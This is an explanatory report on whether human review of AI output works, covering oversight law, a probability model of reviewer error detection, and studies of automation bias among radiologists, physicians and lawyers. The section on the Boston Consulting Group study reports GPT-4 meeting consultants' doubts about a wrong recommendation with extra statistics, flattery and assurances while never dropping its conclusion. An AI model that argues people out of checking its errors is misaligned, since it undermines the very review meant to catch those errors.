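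California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more specifically. Its rules on automated decisions cover significant decisions in fields such as employment, lending and healthcare, and businesses already using such systems must comply from January 2027. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Our reviewer has the authority and perhaps the knowledge, but she has not analysed anything, so the company would still have to give people the notices and other rights that the rules attach to automated decisions.

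### Rules about whether review is possible

American medical-device law addresses human review through conditions on the software. Under a provision Congress passed in 2016, some software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device and is exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules. Among other conditions, the software must let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, even if it explains its recommendations well.

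The FDA issued guidance on this boundary in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The guidance covers what the developer must give the clinician, such as a plain account of the software's logic and the data behind it. In the 2022 version, the FDA also reasoned that a clinician facing an urgent decision may have no time to use this material. That reasoning is sensible and applies well beyond medicine, because an explanation is useless to a reviewer who has twenty seconds. But the boundary depends on the product and its intended use. Software doesn't become a medical device because a doctor approves its recommendation without opening the explanation, so this definition can't be used to judge a twenty-second approval.

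Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a similar structure. It applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI for recruitment and AI in many medical devices. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose as reducing risks that technical safeguards cannot remove.

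Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An organisation whose reviewers approve cases in twenty seconds could have trouble meeting this requirement. A system can satisfy Article 14 even if a reviewer ignores everything it shows her, but an employer that gave her 500 cases to approve in a morning would struggle to argue that it had supported her.

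None of this applies yet, because an amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A firm that cites Article 14 in its marketing today is describing a future duty that will cover few of the reports and briefs professional firms produce.

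### Four conditions for effective oversight

These laws disagree partly because they settle on different ingredients of a good review. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, tried to work out the full set. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

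1. Causal power: the person can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work, or a rejection that the firm ignores by default, gives only the appearance of power.
2. Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what to do about it.
3. Self-control: the person can choose the right action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
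4. Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

The first three, they argue, together make someone morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. This helps in judging firms that name a reviewer to take the blame. If the reviewer lacks the time or information to find the errors, then on this account she is not morally responsible for missing them, whatever her contract says. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same arrangement, in which people are held responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it, and outsiders think humans have more control than they do.

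The conditions help to locate the fault in the approval that took twenty seconds. The reviewer has causal power because she can reject the document, but she lacks epistemic access because she hasn't read the text or seen its sources. The other two conditions depend on why she hurried. If she wanted to leave early, her intentions were at fault. If the firm gave her more documents than she could review, she may have wanted to do the job properly but been unable to. The California rules on automated decisions cover causal power and much of epistemic access, and the Dutch draft also covers the use of that power. None of the definitions above covers the reviewer's intentions, which is understandable, since an inspector can check a job description more easily than a motive.

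Sterz and colleagues' second condition is met if a person knows enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight. So if a careful reviewer misses an invented source, one can always conclude afterwards that she did not know enough. This makes the conditions better for designing a review than for certifying one. Gaube and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This standard comes closest to the effect promise, but none of the laws compared here requires a firm to measure that reduction.

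### Whether the exemptions reward a nominal review

The table sets out how the twenty-second approval fares and what the firm must be able to produce.

| Rule | Does the twenty-second approval count? | Record of the individual review |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | No | Not required of the Code's signatories |
| California AB 3030 | Possibly, for a very short message | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, if the facts come out | No set form, but the firm must be able to show compliance |
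| California's automated-decision rules | No | The definition of human involvement sets none |
| FDA software boundary | Irrelevant, because the test is of the product | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (not yet in force) | Not decisive, because the test is of the design | System logs, which need not show what the reviewer read |

The approval would fail most of the rules that define what a reviewer must do, but none of those rules requires a record that would reliably expose it. This creates an incentive to approve work without checking it properly. Suppose a publisher puts out 1,000 AI-written articles a year on matters of public interest. Checking them properly, at an hour each, takes 1,000 hours, while approving them at twenty seconds each takes about five and a half. If the publisher has signed the Code, both methods can leave the same required paperwork. Labelling the articles would take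 less work than either, but the publisher may fear that readers will trust labelled articles less.

The exemption also rewards real review. If every publisher had to label AI-written text, one that spent 1,000 hours checking its text would have to use the same label as one that spent none. According to the Code, the label tells readers where a text came from and isn't meant to tell them whether to trust it. So exempting reviewed work is less of a problem than taking the firm's word that it was reviewed. It is unknown how many firms abuse the exemption, and the fines or having to name a responsible party will deter some.

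More seriously, human review often removes the duty that would have alerted someone to ask about it. A patient who sees no disclaimer has no reason to ask who checked the message. The effect is stronger under Article 22. Metikoš points out that the Amsterdam court limited the right to an explanation of the algorithm to solely automated decisions, although the Austrian data protection authority had read the same right more broadly in 2020. On the Dutch reading, a company that shows meaningful human involvement also avoids the duty to explain how the algorithm weighed the case, even if the decision rested mostly on the algorithm. The drivers had to go to court to learn that Uber could show little about its reviews.

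Legislators could keep the exemption and remove much of the temptation by granting it only when there is a short record of each review: who did it, what they checked the work against and what they changed. The reviewer could still falsify the record, and the section on evidence covers ways to test for that. But she would have to write that she had checked the sources, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than clicking "approve".

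## How much error a review removes

A reviewer can check every source, keep an honest record of doing so and still miss mistakes. The effect promise, that review lowers errors to a stated level, depends on how many she misses, and none of the firms quoted so far gives a figure. A short calculation shows that even if she finds most errors, many of her reports can still go out with at least one.

### One reviewer

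Suppose a report contains n checkable statements, each with probability p of being wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of errors that the reviewer finds. If she corrects every error she finds, each statement has probability p(1 − d) of still being wrong after review. The expected number of errors left, meaning the average over many such reports, is np(1 − d).

Clients probably care more about whether their own report has any errors left. A single statement is right after review with probability 1 − p(1 − d). If errors are independent, so that one mistake (or one miss) makes another no more likely, the chance that all n statements are right is that number multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one error remains is therefore:

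1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If AI gets 2% of statements wrong on average, about 87% of 100-statement reports contain an error before review. A reviewer who finds 80% of errors leaves an average of 0.4 per report, and about 33% of her reports still contain at least one. At a detection rate of 50%, 63% do. To reduce that share to 5%, she would have to find more than 97% of the errors. If reports have 1,000 statements, 98% still contain an error at a detection rate of 80%. A firm can therefore truthfully say that its review removes 80% of errors even when most of its long reports contain one.

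The independence assumption is doubtful because AI errors often come in groups, like Deloitte's six footnotes to one nonexistent book. Suppose the 100 statements fall into 25 blocks of four, each entirely right or entirely wrong, and the reviewer catches either all the errors in a block or none. The average number of errors left is still 0.4, but only about 10% of reports contain any, and those contain at least four. The first formula therefore still holds when errors are grouped, but the second doesn't.

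In practice, d depends heavily on the kind of error. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students review real debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. The students checked whether each claim met a list of legal requirements, with at most ten minutes per case. Half had an AI tool that recommended an answer on each requirement and linked it to passages in the file. The table shows how many of the files' defects each group found.

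| What the students checked | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Balance owed | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% |

The numbers of defects are small, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance. The spread between rows is harder to dismiss, and it makes any single advertised detection rate suspect. Working conditions also matter. Without AI, the students rejected 73% of the cases with the most serious defects. Staff at the Los Angeles court that originally handled these cases spend about four minutes on each. The court rejected none of a random sample of 92, although Worledge and colleagues found that six should have been rejected. Later sections cover the effect of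 volume and how a firm could measure its own d.

### A second reviewer

Many firms have a second person review important work. If two reviewers each find 80% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 4% (20% of 20%), and the share of 100-statement reports with an error falls from 33% after one review to about 8% after two. This is the best case. If the second reviewer finds only 40% of the errors the first missed, the share falls only to about 21%.

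That lower figure can occur even with a good second reviewer. Suppose two thirds of the errors are easy and both reviewers always find them. The remaining third are hard, and each reviewer has a 40% chance of finding each one. Each reviewer alone then finds 80% of all errors, but the errors the first one misses are all hard, so the second finds only 40% of them. A third reviewer of the same ability brings the share of faulty reports down to 13%. If the misses were independent, three reviewers would bring it below 2%.

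Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when misses are independent. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of errors the two reviewers miss, both miss an error with probability:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses the same formula for a person and an AI making the same decision. For the two reviewers above, the formula gives 4% + 16% × ρ, and the case with hard and easy errors corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The paper also derives a correlation threshold above which no rule for combining two judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge. The simple version of this threshold holds only for judges not much better than a coin toss. The threshold also matters less here, because a reviewer who finds that a cited book doesn't exist can show her colleague, and they need no rule for deciding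 whom to believe.

Two reviewers who see the same draft tend to miss the same errors. If neither has the source documents, neither can see what the draft omits. Both also start from the AI's account of the problem, so a false claim that seems plausible to one is likely to seem plausible to the other. The second reviewer may also read faster because the first has already signed off.

Some cases are hard for everyone, so even people who never see the AI's answer tend to struggle where it fails. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgments on questions such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous or a video is fake. When the AI was wrong and one person, judging independently, was right, a second independent person was also right only 47% of the time. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second was right 71% of the time.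 A firm paying for a second reviewer would probably gain more by giving her the sources, or asking her to redo a calculation, than by sending her the same draft.

### When a reviewer makes the work worse

The formulas so far assume that a reviewer never spoils anything. But she may change a correct figure to a wrong one, or cut a true statement because she can't find its source. Let h be the share of correct statements that she makes wrong. The error rate after review is then:

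p(1 − d) + (1 − p)h

Without review it was p. Review lowers accuracy when the damage, (1 − p)h, is greater than the repair, pd, which means when:

h > pd / (1 − p)

With p at 2% and d at 80%, the break-even point is about 1.6%. A reviewer who spoils 1% of correct statements still lowers the error rate, but only from 2% to about 1.4%, and 75% of her 100-statement reports go out with at least one error, compared with 33% for a colleague who spoils nothing. If the AI improves until only 0.2% of its statements are wrong, the break-even point falls to about 0.16%, or roughly one correct statement in 600, so the reviewer has to be more careful before changing anything.

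A correction counts towards d only if the new text is right. Deloitte quickly replaced the nonexistent book with a real chapter, but that did not establish that the new text was right.

Berger and colleagues' data suggest that harmful overrides are common when people have the last word. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person initially disagreed, and people then adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time. In another 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their own answer 80% of the time. On these averages, people discarded a right AI answer in about 14 cases out of every 100 and corrected a wrong one in about 10. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, people corrected about 45% of its wrong answers (d) and discarded about 18% of its right ones (h). That h is above the break-even point of 13.5%, so using the AI's answer every time would have been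 slightly more accurate.

This rough calculation hides differences between tasks, and in some of the ten datasets people with AI advice did better than the AI alone. The tasks were also short judgments with two possible answers. Someone reviewing a report can open the source and check the answer, which should make h much lower.

Judges show a similar pattern. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithmic recommendations in court, reports that judges often override the recommendations and cites evidence that only some judges outperform the algorithm. Those judges seem to use information that the algorithm lacks. When other judges override it, they may add mistakes.

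Berger and colleagues propose a different procedure, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides only if they disagree. This procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate. A firm that adopted it could truthfully report better results while catching fewer of the AI's mistakes, although most clients would expect a human check to catch more of them.

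### What experiments on people and AI together have found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest early survey of this evidence, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

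Generative AI has not changed this. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers, almost none of which were in the earlier survey. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium-sized gain. They did 0.35 worse than whichever of the two was better alone, compared with 0.23 in the earlier survey. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, so the second comparison rests on much less evidence. The experiments also cover many ways of working together, not only a person checking a finished output. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain this.

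These averages don't rule out useful review. In Worledge and colleagues' study, students with the AI tool were more accurate than either the tool alone or unaided students on six of the seven requirements. On the debtor's address, for example, unaided students were right 85% of the time, the tool 89% and students using it 92%. Students using the tool caught most of its mistakes, probably because its links to the file let them check an answer faster than they could work it out. Their lead over the tool alone was only one to three percentage points and was not statistically significant. The tool also ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model, and a stronger one would leave less for people to add.

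*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a clearer success in question answering. Teams of people and AI systems got 81.7% of answers right, while people alone got little more than a third. Choosing the best AI on the team for each question would have got about three quarters right. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AI responses, so much of the human players' contribution must have come from choosing well between the AIs' answers, which a reviewer with a single draft can't do.

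Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis, published in Science in October 2026, bears on whether doctors should review AI at all. The AI worked through simulated cases step by step, deciding what to ask the patient and which tests to order (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*). General physicians did the same with textbooks and the internet. Park (2026) reports the results in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), on the Korean news site iNews24. On 304 very difficult published cases, the AI reached the right diagnosis in 83% and the physicians in 36%. On emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Park also notes the criticism that specialists or teams, not generalists, would normally handle cases as difficult as the 304.

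The physicians in the study never saw the AI's diagnoses, so it gives neither d nor h. The AI was wrong in 17% of the difficult cases and the physicians were right in 36%, so they could have been right in every case the AI got wrong, or in none of them. A physician who always preferred her own diagnosis would bring accuracy down to 36%. One who always knew when to prefer it would get between 83% and 100%. If a reviewing physician corrected 36% of the AI's errors, which is only a guess, then by the break-even formula she would lower accuracy if she overturned more than about one in fourteen of its correct diagnoses. Her real d could be higher, because noticing that a diagnosis conflicts with a blood test may be much easier than finding the right diagnosis. Measuring it would require an experiment that shows physicians the AI's answers.

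### How much of the outcome the reviewer decides

A reviewer who approves almost everything raises a different question, which is whether she affects the result at all. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure this. Call the machine's output Y and the final outcome Z. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a certain event has zero. The person's share of responsibility is:

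Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's output is known. The person's share is therefore 0 if the machine's output determines the outcome, and 1 if the outcome doesn't depend on that output.

Suppose an AI recommends approving half of all loan applications and rejecting the rest, and a reviewer follows 98% of its recommendations of each kind. Before anyone sees the recommendation, the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, so its entropy, H(Z), is one bit. Afterwards, the only uncertainty is whether the reviewer will override the AI. She does so 2% of the time, which leaves an entropy of about 0.14 bits, so she determines about 14% of the outcome. If she agreed 99.9% of the time, she would determine about 1%.

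This measures influence but not quality. A reviewer who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would score 100%. A low override rate (the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject) is ambiguous for the same reason. If the AI gets 2% of statements wrong, a reviewer with a d of 80% who leaves the correct statements alone changes only 1.6% of all statements. Someone who changed 1.6% at random would have the same override rate but find almost none of the errors.

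A reviewer who often agrees with the machine isn't necessarily lazy. Douer and Meyer modelled a perfectly rational operator who decides whether a weapon system should engage each target. Once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20%. At three times as good, it is close to zero. The rational operator mostly agrees because the machine is mostly right. The calculation assumes that she knows how good the machine is and has independent evidence. A reviewer whose only evidence is the AI's draft would presumably contribute even less. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading, because that person may hardly influence the outcome.

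The entropy measure needs many decisions, so it can't assess one approval that went wrong. Douer and Meyer (2023) added two measures for single cases in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. One compares how much the person's own information and the machine's information each shaped her view of the situation. The other rates how reasonable her action was given what she knew, with 1 for the best available choice and scores closer to 0 for worse ones. A reviewer who approves a false figure after a sensible check might score well on the second measure, even though the client still has a false figure.

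### What an error count leaves out

Defenders of human review can reply that reviewers do more than find errors. A reviewer may know things about the client that nobody told the AI, notice that the report answers the wrong question, and listen when someone objects to the result. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of experts scoring sleep recordings, shows how the benefit of human review can depend on what is measured. Experts with AI help typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual events. But when they used a transparent AI as a quality-control step, they often beat the AI on the totals that matter to clinicians. The study also argues for keeping people involved because they cope better with unusual cases and support accountability.

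Errors also differ in importance. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents running laboratory experiments and detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the worker agents' errors in three experiments. The person also introduced some errors, mostly slips and misreadings. But the person noticed that the measurements had shifted towards the wrong structure of the material, which led the agents to find and correct a bias in their data collection. Counting detected errors gives this one the same weight as a typing mistake. Weighting each error by its likely harm would fix part of the problem, but someone would still have to judge the harm.

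A route for complaint is harder to express as a detection rate. In the fourth Uber driver's case, the Amsterdam court counted the interview as human involvement, regardless of Uber's error rate.

The reply is a good reason to keep people involved, but a weaker one for having someone read every output. Most of these benefits come from people who frame the task, know the client and can reopen a decision, and they don't have to be the ones who check the draft. The benefits also don't support a claim about accuracy. A partner might discuss the nurse-staffing report with the hospitals, learn that two wards are about to close and rightly rewrite the main recommendation, and still miss that the nurse-to-bed ratio is wrong.

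## Why checking a finished draft differs from judging afresh

Working out a nurse-to-bed ratio from the hospitals' own figures is a different task from reading the ratio in an AI's draft and asking whether it looks right. Checking the draft is quicker, which is a large part of the reason for using AI, but it also exposes the reviewer to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Experiments, most of them on doctors, suggest that experts often judge an AI's answer less well than they would judge the question themselves. Clients who hear that an expert reviews the AI's output may assume the two are equally reliable.

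### Two forms of automation bias

van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, distinguishes two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. A radiologist commits the first if she calls a harmless shadow suspicious because the software did, and the second if she passes over a tumour that the software left unmarked.

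Someone reviewing a written draft can make both errors, and the second is harder to avoid. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, says that the only way to find a binding precedent the AI left out is to redo the research, and concludes that reviewing the output cannot meet the lawyer's duty "even in principle". That goes a little too far, since a specialist who already knows the precedent will notice that it is missing, although only because she did the research for an earlier case.

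Automation bias is hard to prove from a single decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that establishing a psychological bias usually takes several data points. Nobody can tell, for example, whether Deloitte's reviewers trusted the AI's reference to a nonexistent book or never looked at the footnotes. Experiments can better separate these explanations, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong and can compare how people respond to right and wrong ones.

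### Why agreeing is easier than checking

People reviewing a draft tend to stay close to the answer it gives, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A consultant deciding for herself how many nurses a ward needs must consider how ill the patients are, how long the shifts last and how many staff are usually off sick. If she reads "one nurse to six beds" in a draft, she may ask only whether six is reasonable, even though five or eight might have seemed reasonable too.

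AI drafts also give few signs of where they are weak. A junior colleague who is unsure may hedge, leave a gap or write a clumsy paragraph, while an AI can state a guess as confidently as a fact. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Some of the American public defenders quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) find misleading summaries harder to detect than plainly wrong citations. One of them said specialist legal tools often cite real cases that don't support the point.

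The effort of checking varies with the task. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can recheck it in seconds. When it writes out a diagnosis, checking takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI has helped doctors in trials of detection but not in a randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why access helped so little, and the doctors may have dismissed good suggestions. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, also cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If so, reviewers are most tempted to agree with the AI on complex questions, which are also the ones clients most want an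 expert to judge.

People treat advice from other people in a similar way. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A partner who reviews a junior's draft therefore faces some of the same difficulty, but it helps that she learns over the years who is careless with numbers and can ask how someone arrived at a figure.

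### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The best-known measurement comes from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms each group rated correctly.

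| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a smaller simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that the more advanced residents' odds of following the AI into error were about a tenth of the others'. The residents in that simulation worked from written descriptions rather than images. A firm that promises review by "a qualified professional" could be offering someone from either the top or the bottom row of the table.

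These numbers can't be applied directly to a hospital. No patient depended on the ratings, which may have made the readers less careful. On the other hand, the system was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which gave the readers many chances to notice that it was unreliable. Dratsch and colleagues also had no group working without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own.

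In a study published in July 2026, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham compared how readers assessed mammograms with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. In the cases of the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intensively when using the tool.

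The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases where it marked something suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without. One explanation is that a mark gives the reader something specific to examine and reject, while an unmarked image gives her no reason to look harder. Dratsch and colleagues' readers, who followed many false alarms, saw a category for the mammogram but no marked spot to inspect. Chen's study is weak evidence for this explanation because it had ten readers and a test set with far more AI mistakes than normal. If the explanation is right, someone reviewing a report is more likely to catch a false statement she can look up than a risk the draft never mentions.

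AI can still improve screening overall, even if it sometimes misleads its users. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%.

### Doctors given wrong advice in words

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial in Pakistan that examined the question using text instead of images. The 44 physicians in the trial had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

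Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases had errors in the advice, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. The physicians didn't have to look at the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial compared faulty advice with mostly right advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better with no AI.

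Another 2025 study came closer to how people approve drafts in everyday work. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

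Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Since they missed the errors in about two thirds of the faulty drafts, they must have edited roughly a fifth to a third of them without fixing the error. A doctor can improve the tone of a message or add a greeting without checking the medical content.

Doctors appear more selective in real use. In a New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't show that they reject the right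 drafts, since a doctor might discard one because it is too long and send another that gives the wrong dose.

### How many of the errors would have happened anyway

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI hasn't necessarily copied it, since some cases are hard for everyone. To measure automation bias properly, researchers need to know how often doctors make the same mistake without seeing the AI's answer.

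In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied 260 spoken consultations that thirteen Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the others, the assistant still generated suggestions, but the doctors couldn't see them.

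When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. So about two thirds of the agreement with wrong advice might have occurred without the advice. The remaining 17 percentage points may be due to automation bias, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in a study of this size. Any experiment that counts agreement with a wrong answer without this comparison could overstate the effect of the advice.

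The assistant helped overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. However, the doctors without the assistant couldn't look anything up, which would be unusual in a clinic. One of the study's authors is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Other evidence suggests that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI. Wrong readings from older machines have also affected patients' treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's activity, that software had wrongly read as showing an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases,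 and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, reports a more encouraging result. The researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments into their own notes, and found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had its help and the notes of doctors who didn't. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, so the result is weak evidence of what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

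### Consultants who questioned the model

A study at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) suggests that asking an AI to explain or justify a doubtful answer is a poor way for a consultant to check it. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick logged 4,339 prompts from 72 BCG employees who were using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes what happened when the consultants tried to validate GPT-4's recommendations.

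When consultants questioned its conclusion, GPT-4 first responded with more statistics and detail to support it. If they persisted, its replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the conclusion. Further questions produced a wider mix of arguments, including claims about credibility and language that presented the exchange as a partnership. The harder the consultants pushed, the more strongly GPT-4's replies argued for its recommendation, even when the recommendation was wrong.

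A consultant in this position has only collected more text from the source she doubted, though she may feel that she has tested the answer thoroughly. Each new statistic is another thing to check. The study's logs record how the model replied, but not how often the consultants gave in. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may respond differently. A model that abandoned its answer at the first challenge would be no more useful for checking, because it would abandon right answers too.

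Walsh advises checking facts outside the chat. He also passes on the researchers' suggestion that firms use separate AI "judge agents" to criticise the first system's output. A judge agent may share the first system's blind spots, just as two human reviewers can miss the same errors. The consultant can open the company's accounts for evidence that doesn't depend on any model.

### Lawyers and auditors

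Experiments that give practising lawyers or auditors AI drafts with known errors seem to be rare. Worledge and colleagues' study of debt cases is one of the closest in law, but it had students check court files rather than lawyers review an AI-written brief.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across invented citations reported verifying AI output more often. The students may overstate how much they check, and the paper calls for research on practising advocates. If the pattern is real, people may learn to look for the kind of error they have already encountered. A lawyer who once cited a nonexistent case may look up every case name without reading the rulings to see whether they support her argument.

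The medical results probably extend to law and audit, since lawyers and auditors also start from the AI's draft and find agreeing easier than checking, but the effect could be larger or smaller. A litigator knows that an opponent will search her brief for mistakes, which gives her a reason to be careful. An auditor who reviews an AI's list of the risks in a company's accounts often has no correct list to compare it with, and a missing risk may go unnoticed for years.

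### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewer form her own view before she sees the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for the purpose. One group saw the AI's analysis of each case before giving their own. The other group wrote down their answers first and could revise them afterwards. In both groups, the AI then compared the two analyses and commented on where they disagreed.

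Judging first brought no measurable benefit. The physicians who did so scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards, while those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The three-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the analysis first did significantly better.

The likely reason is that the AI was usually right. It scored nearly 90% on its own, so staying close to its answer was mostly a good idea. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in its output, so the trial can't show whether judging first protects people when the AI is wrong, which is the situation the remedy is for. The physicians who judged first made worse decisions after consulting the AI in 8% of cases and better ones in 36%.

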